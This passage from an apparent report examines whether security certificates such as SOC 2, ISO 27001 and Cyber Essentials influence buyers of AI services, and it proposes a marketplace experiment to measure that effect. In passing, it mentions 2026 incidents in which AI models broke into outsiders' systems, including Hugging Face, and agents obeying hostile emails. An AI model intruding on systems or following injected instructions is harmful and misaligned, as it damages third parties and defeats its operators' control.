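Several researchers have looked at share prices instead, reasoning that investors will pay more for a company if they expect its certificate to bring in business. They compare the company's share price around the certification date with the price expected from the wider market's movement. When the outsourcing company Capita renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate in December 2017, its shares rose 0.787% that day, 0.748 percentage points more than the 0.039% expected from the market's movement.

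*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) examined share price changes around 145 Cyber Essentials certificates and 76 ISO 27001 certificates. Share prices rose by an unexplained 1.06% on average over the six trading days around a Cyber Essentials certificate. They fell by about 1.2% around an ISO 27001 certificate, which is odd because ISO 27001 is much more demanding.

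One possible explanation is that some British government contracts are open only to companies with Cyber Essentials, so investors can see how the certificate might lead to sales. ISO 27001 doesn't automatically give companies access to contracts in this way, and investors may mostly see its cost. Malliouris and Simpson cite earlier research that fits this explanation. It found that share prices rose after security spending that a company could use commercially and fell after spending meant only to improve security.

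The Cyber Essentials result is fragile, though. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the average rise shrank from 1.06% to 0.30%, and only 54.5% of the certificates came with any rise. The original figure also seems too large. It would add £53 million to the value of a £5 billion company, which is a lot for taking basic precautions, especially if the company had held the same certificate the year before.

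Other studies of ISO 27001 disagree with this one and with each other. Malliouris and Simpson describe a study by Deane and colleagues of 111 American certification announcements, in which share prices rose by 0.72% over two days. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011) found that investors did not react to announcements and that, after a breach, they treated certified and uncertified companies alike. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* also found no benefit in share prices or financial results. It suggests that people see good security as an obligation rather than an advantage, and that most certificates cover only part of a company.

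Given these mixed results, the effect of ISO 27001 on an average listed company is probably small or close to zero. It could be larger for a company like Larch, because an unknown supplier has more to prove than a listed company, which is usually well known. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied the spread of ISO 27001 across 128 countries and found signs that companies use it to prove themselves, especially where regulation is looser.

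#### What companies pay for SOC reports

Research on SOC 2 and sales is even scarcer. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies had SOC audits, and that companies that managed data for other businesses were more likely to have them. Having a SOC audit was associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. Google's parent company paid $6.2 million for its SOC audits in 2018.

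Schoenfeld reasons that managers would not pay this much unless they expected to get at least as much back. At a profit margin of 20%, a company would need about $4.5 million a year in extra sales to recover $900,000. Managers can be wrong, but it's unlikely that so many large companies would keep paying for something their customers ignored.

However, the return need not come from extra sales. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020), an earlier version of the research, notes that Amazon's cloud business could not let every customer inspect its systems without serious disruption. One SOC audit replaces thousands of separate inspections, which saves Amazon money even if every customer would have bought anyway. The same paper warns that companies without a SOC audit may lose contracts. Some of the fees also pay for SOC 1 reports, which have a different purpose from SOC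 2 reports. Customers need SOC 1 reports for their own financial audits.

Replacing separate inspections should also shorten the time to sign a contract. Podrecca argues this for ISO 27001, but neither Podrecca nor Schoenfeld measures the effect. Suppliers and compliance companies often claim that a SOC 2 report speeds up sales, and they are probably right in many cases. A supplier with a sales database could test this fairly easily by comparing the time from first meeting to signature before and after it got a report, but it would have to allow for other changes over the same period.

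### Customers that insist on a certificate

The clearest evidence on how a certificate affects a supplier's chance of being considered comes from contracts that exclude companies without one. A useful case is Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government evaluated after ten years. The government surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had one.

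CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) says that certificate users reported that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate. CyberSmart sells certification, so it has an interest in this figure, but the figure comes from a government survey. Suppliers without the certificate could not compete for those contracts. The share must be lower across the whole economy, since companies whose customers never ask for a certificate are less likely to get one and so less likely to be among the users surveyed.

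Only 15% of Cyber Essentials users required their own suppliers to hold the certificate, according to CyberSmart. Users were apparently more likely to face the requirement than to impose it, perhaps because a few large customers, including government departments, account for many of the contracts. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* evaluation concludes that organisations do use the certificate when choosing suppliers.

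Most British businesses can't be responding much to their suppliers' audits, because they don't check their suppliers' security. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that 6% assess cyber risks in their wider supply chain. More may check their direct suppliers. Even so, a small AI supplier that sells mainly to other small businesses could go a long time without a customer asking for an audit.

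### Experiments with labels

An experiment can avoid the problem that stronger companies are more likely to get certified, because the researcher decides who sees the certificate. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, reports an early experiment on AI. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more, chosen to resemble the general population. A certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the system made high-stakes decisions.

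This is some evidence for the fourth effect, wider use, but the participants were ordinary users imagining a situation, with no budget, no deadline and no colleague urging them to buy the cheaper product. A label is also hard to miss in a short description of an imaginary system, whereas the payroll company's officer would see Larch's certificate among hundreds of pages of other documents. The effect on a real purchase could be much smaller.

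*The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors’ Responses* reports an online test in which 202 people judged a company as investors after a data breach. They reacted less harshly if an independent body had certified the company. The certificate may have helped less if the certification body had ties to the company's financial auditor. But in the 2011 study of real share prices, certificates made no difference after a breach. The two results are compatible if real investors mostly don't know or don't remember which companies have certificates.

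The finding about ties is encouraging for advocates of stricter audits because it suggests that people may discount a certificate when they can see a reason to doubt the certifier. But participants apparently learned of the tie from the scenario. A buyer usually has to look for one, and a Delve client's customers would have had difficulty finding it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an independent audit affects real business buyers of AI.

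### What AI buyers say they want

Investors in AI companies have paid for some of the most widely quoted surveys of AI buyers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The firm reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when buyers chose a model.

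Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for its mid-2025 report and found that performance mattered most. A year earlier, its *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* reported that buyers who switched models mentioned security and safety most often (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). Buyers' priorities may have changed between the two surveys, or small differences in the questions or respondents may have changed which factor came first.

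A more basic problem is that technology chiefs can call security important in a survey without having to act on it, and few would call it unimportant. Asking which supplier the company most recently rejected, and why, would be more informative. The surveys also treat security as one item, so a buyer who trusts a developer's security page and a buyer who reads the full SOC 2 report would both tick the same box.

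Surveys about habits are somewhat more reliable. In the 2026 survey on vetting outside companies, most organisations did not track how those companies used or governed AI, so they had little basis for rewarding the ones that governed it well.

### What AI buyers have done

Buyers' behavior is better evidence than their answers, though it usually has several possible explanations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its first version of ChatGPT for large companies, in August 2023 and advertised it as SOC 2 compliant. By then, according to the launch announcement, people at more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had registered ChatGPT accounts with their work email addresses. These employees were using a product that was not designed for their companies' security requirements.

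Many of those companies had presumably never approved it. An employee can open an account in a minute, without the purchasing department having a chance to ask for a SOC 2 report. The university departments that bought $40-a-month software without telling the purchasing office did much the same. Some employers reacted to the risk. In May 2023, for example, Samsung banned staff from using such tools after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.

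Bloomberg reported that 260 businesses had signed up for ChatGPT Enterprise by January 2024, about four months after its launch. These sign-ups don't show whether the SOC 2 report influenced buyers, because OpenAI never sold the same product without the report. From the first day, the product also included faster access to OpenAI's best model, tools for managing employees' accounts and a promise not to train on customers' data, all of which could have attracted buyers. It would be similarly hard to isolate the report's effect for other developers that got their first SOC 2 report while their models were improving quickly.

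#### Chinese models

Business buyers have also ignored some security warnings. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because these were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says that the chairs called this a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

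A buyer could reasonably care a great deal about audits and still choose a Chinese model that it can download, so this is limited evidence that capability and price matter more than assurance. The buyer can run the model on its own computers, or on those of an American cloud provider with its own SOC 2 report. Its customers' data need never reach the Chinese developer, so an audit of that developer's data storage would be largely irrelevant. The model itself could still have hidden weaknesses, but a SOC 2 examination would not normally test for those.

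A buyer may learn little about one supplier from another's certificates. Cursor's maker, for example, holds several certificates and also appears in the chairs' report for using Chinese models. A customer who looked only at the certificates would not learn which model the product uses.

#### After the incidents of 2026

If buyers reacted strongly to evidence about security, some should have left OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' models broke into outsiders' systems. Neither company has published how many customers left for this reason, and total revenue would not show it, because revenue from new customers could offset the losses. Many business contracts also run for a year or more, so a customer alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face may be unable to leave until 2027 and may only now be choosing a replacement.

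Buyers rarely change suppliers. In Menlo's 2025 survey, only 11% had moved to a different model developer in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one. Even if an incident made customers twice as likely to leave, most would stay.

The Delve allegations are a cleaner test in one respect, because they cast doubt on the audits and not on the products. Several of Delve's clients, including Lovable and the maker of LiteLLM, quickly looked for another route to certification. They could have saved money by dropping their certificates, so they evidently thought customers wanted them. But there are no public figures on whether any of these companies lost customers while its audit was in doubt. If few did, buyers might never have relied on the audits, or they might have accepted the promise of new ones.

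### Whether certificates only clear a hurdle

Many people in the industry believe that capability and price decide which AI service a company buys, and that a certificate only satisfies the buyer's security department. If so, a certificate would affect whether a buyer considers a supplier, and perhaps how quickly the buyer signs, but would have little effect on price. Buyers would also treat a report with many failed tests much like one with none, as long as the auditor's opinion was favourable.

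Most of the evidence fits this view. Suppliers get SOC reports because customers ask for them, and some British contracts require a certificate without giving extra credit for a better one. We would also expect the mixed results for ISO 27001 if certified companies were mainly meeting an obligation. The strongest contrary evidence is partial support for the idea that certified Indian software firms charge higher prices, but it is old and concerns a different kind of certificate. The growth of certified factories is consistent with either explanation, because they would grow whether customers preferred the certificate or just refused to deal with anyone who lacked it.

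But a report that only meets a buyer's minimum requirement can be worth a lot to a supplier. Suppose 40% of potential customers refuse to consider an AI agent without a SOC 2 report, and the rest don't care. Getting a report then increases the number of customers Larch can compete for by two-thirds, from 60 in every 100 to all 100.

The advantage fades as other suppliers get reports. If Larch is the only one of ten similar suppliers with a report, it has no competition for those 40 customers. Once all ten have reports, each can expect to win only four of them. Every supplier then pays for an audit that gives it no advantage over the others, but none can safely stop. A researcher who studied the market at that point would find that audits had no effect on which supplier customers chose.

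A pass-or-fail requirement gives suppliers little reason to improve security above the minimum, which is where AI suppliers differ most. Larch could spend the same money on stopping its agent from obeying hostile emails or on a feature that customers will notice in a demonstration. If the security officer asks only whether Larch has a SOC 2 report, Larch will choose the feature. AIUC-1 might change this if buyers started comparing test results, but so far they have mostly seen only whether a supplier has the certificate.

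The officer could address this by making the company's purchasing rules stricter, for instance by requiring that the audit cover the exact product and listing the failed tests that would rule a supplier out. One company with 200 employees will hardly change Larch's behaviour, but a few hundred customers with the same rule probably would, as the British government's contract requirements suggest.

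### An experiment that could measure the effect

No published study isolates the effect of independent assurance on purchases of AI services. A software marketplace, or a group of universities that buy together, could run an experiment to isolate it.

Suppose 30 suppliers on a marketplace for AI agents have each had their current product audited but have not yet advertised the audit. When a buyer opens a supplier's page, the marketplace randomly decides whether to offer a one-page summary signed by the auditor. Buyers who don't get the offer can still request the report, so nobody loses access to safety information. Each supplier's product, price and security are the same for both groups of buyers, so stronger suppliers can't distort the comparison.

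Some buyers in the second group will ask for the report, and some in the first will ignore it. Suppose 90% of the first group and 30% of the second see the audit result, and 36% of the first group and 30% of the second shortlist the supplier. The offer raised the share of buyers who saw the result by 60 percentage points and the share who shortlisted the supplier by six. Among buyers who saw the result only because of the offer, seeing it raised shortlisting by about 6 / 0.6 = 10 points.

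The number of buyers needed depends on which effect the researchers measure. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, by the usual statistical standard.

| Outcome | Without the offer | With the offer | Buyers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reaches the shortlist | 30% | 36% | About 960 |
| Buyer signs a contract | 5% | 6% | About 8,100 |

Shortlisting would be fairly easy to study, and purchases much harder. Price, usage and time to sign are harder still, because they can be measured only for buyers who sign a contract. If each group had 960 buyers and 5% signed, there would be only about 48 contracts in each. The two groups' contracts might also not be comparable. If the audit attracted cautious companies that take a long time over every purchase, the average time to sign could go up even though the audit had shortened it for each of them.

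A second experiment could avoid some of this by starting later, once a buyer has shortlisted a supplier. The marketplace could then choose at random whether the supplier sends its full report before the first meeting or only on request. The researchers would count the days until each buyer signs, over a fixed period of perhaps nine months, and would also count the buyers who never sign. They could compare discounts from the list price and check after six months how many employees used the agent each week and which records it could open.

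A third group of buyers could see only a SOC 2 logo. If the logo influenced buyers as much as the signed summary, and suppliers with many failed tests gained as much as suppliers with few, buyers would be responding to the existence of an audit rather than its findings. Testing this is perhaps the most useful part of the experiment, because the result would show whether a supplier has any commercial reason to choose a strict auditor.

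The marketplace would need suppliers' permission, and those with embarrassing reports would be the least willing to give it. It could ask suppliers, before their audits began, to commit to taking part whatever the auditor found.

The joint AICPA and AIUC certification is still in its pilot stage, so it could also be used to test whether assurance affects sales. If more companies apply than the pilot can take, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and compare the sales of those admitted with the sales of those that had to wait. This would measure the whole effect of certification, including the effect of any weaknesses companies fixed during the process, whereas the marketplace experiment would measure only how buyers responded to the auditor's findings.
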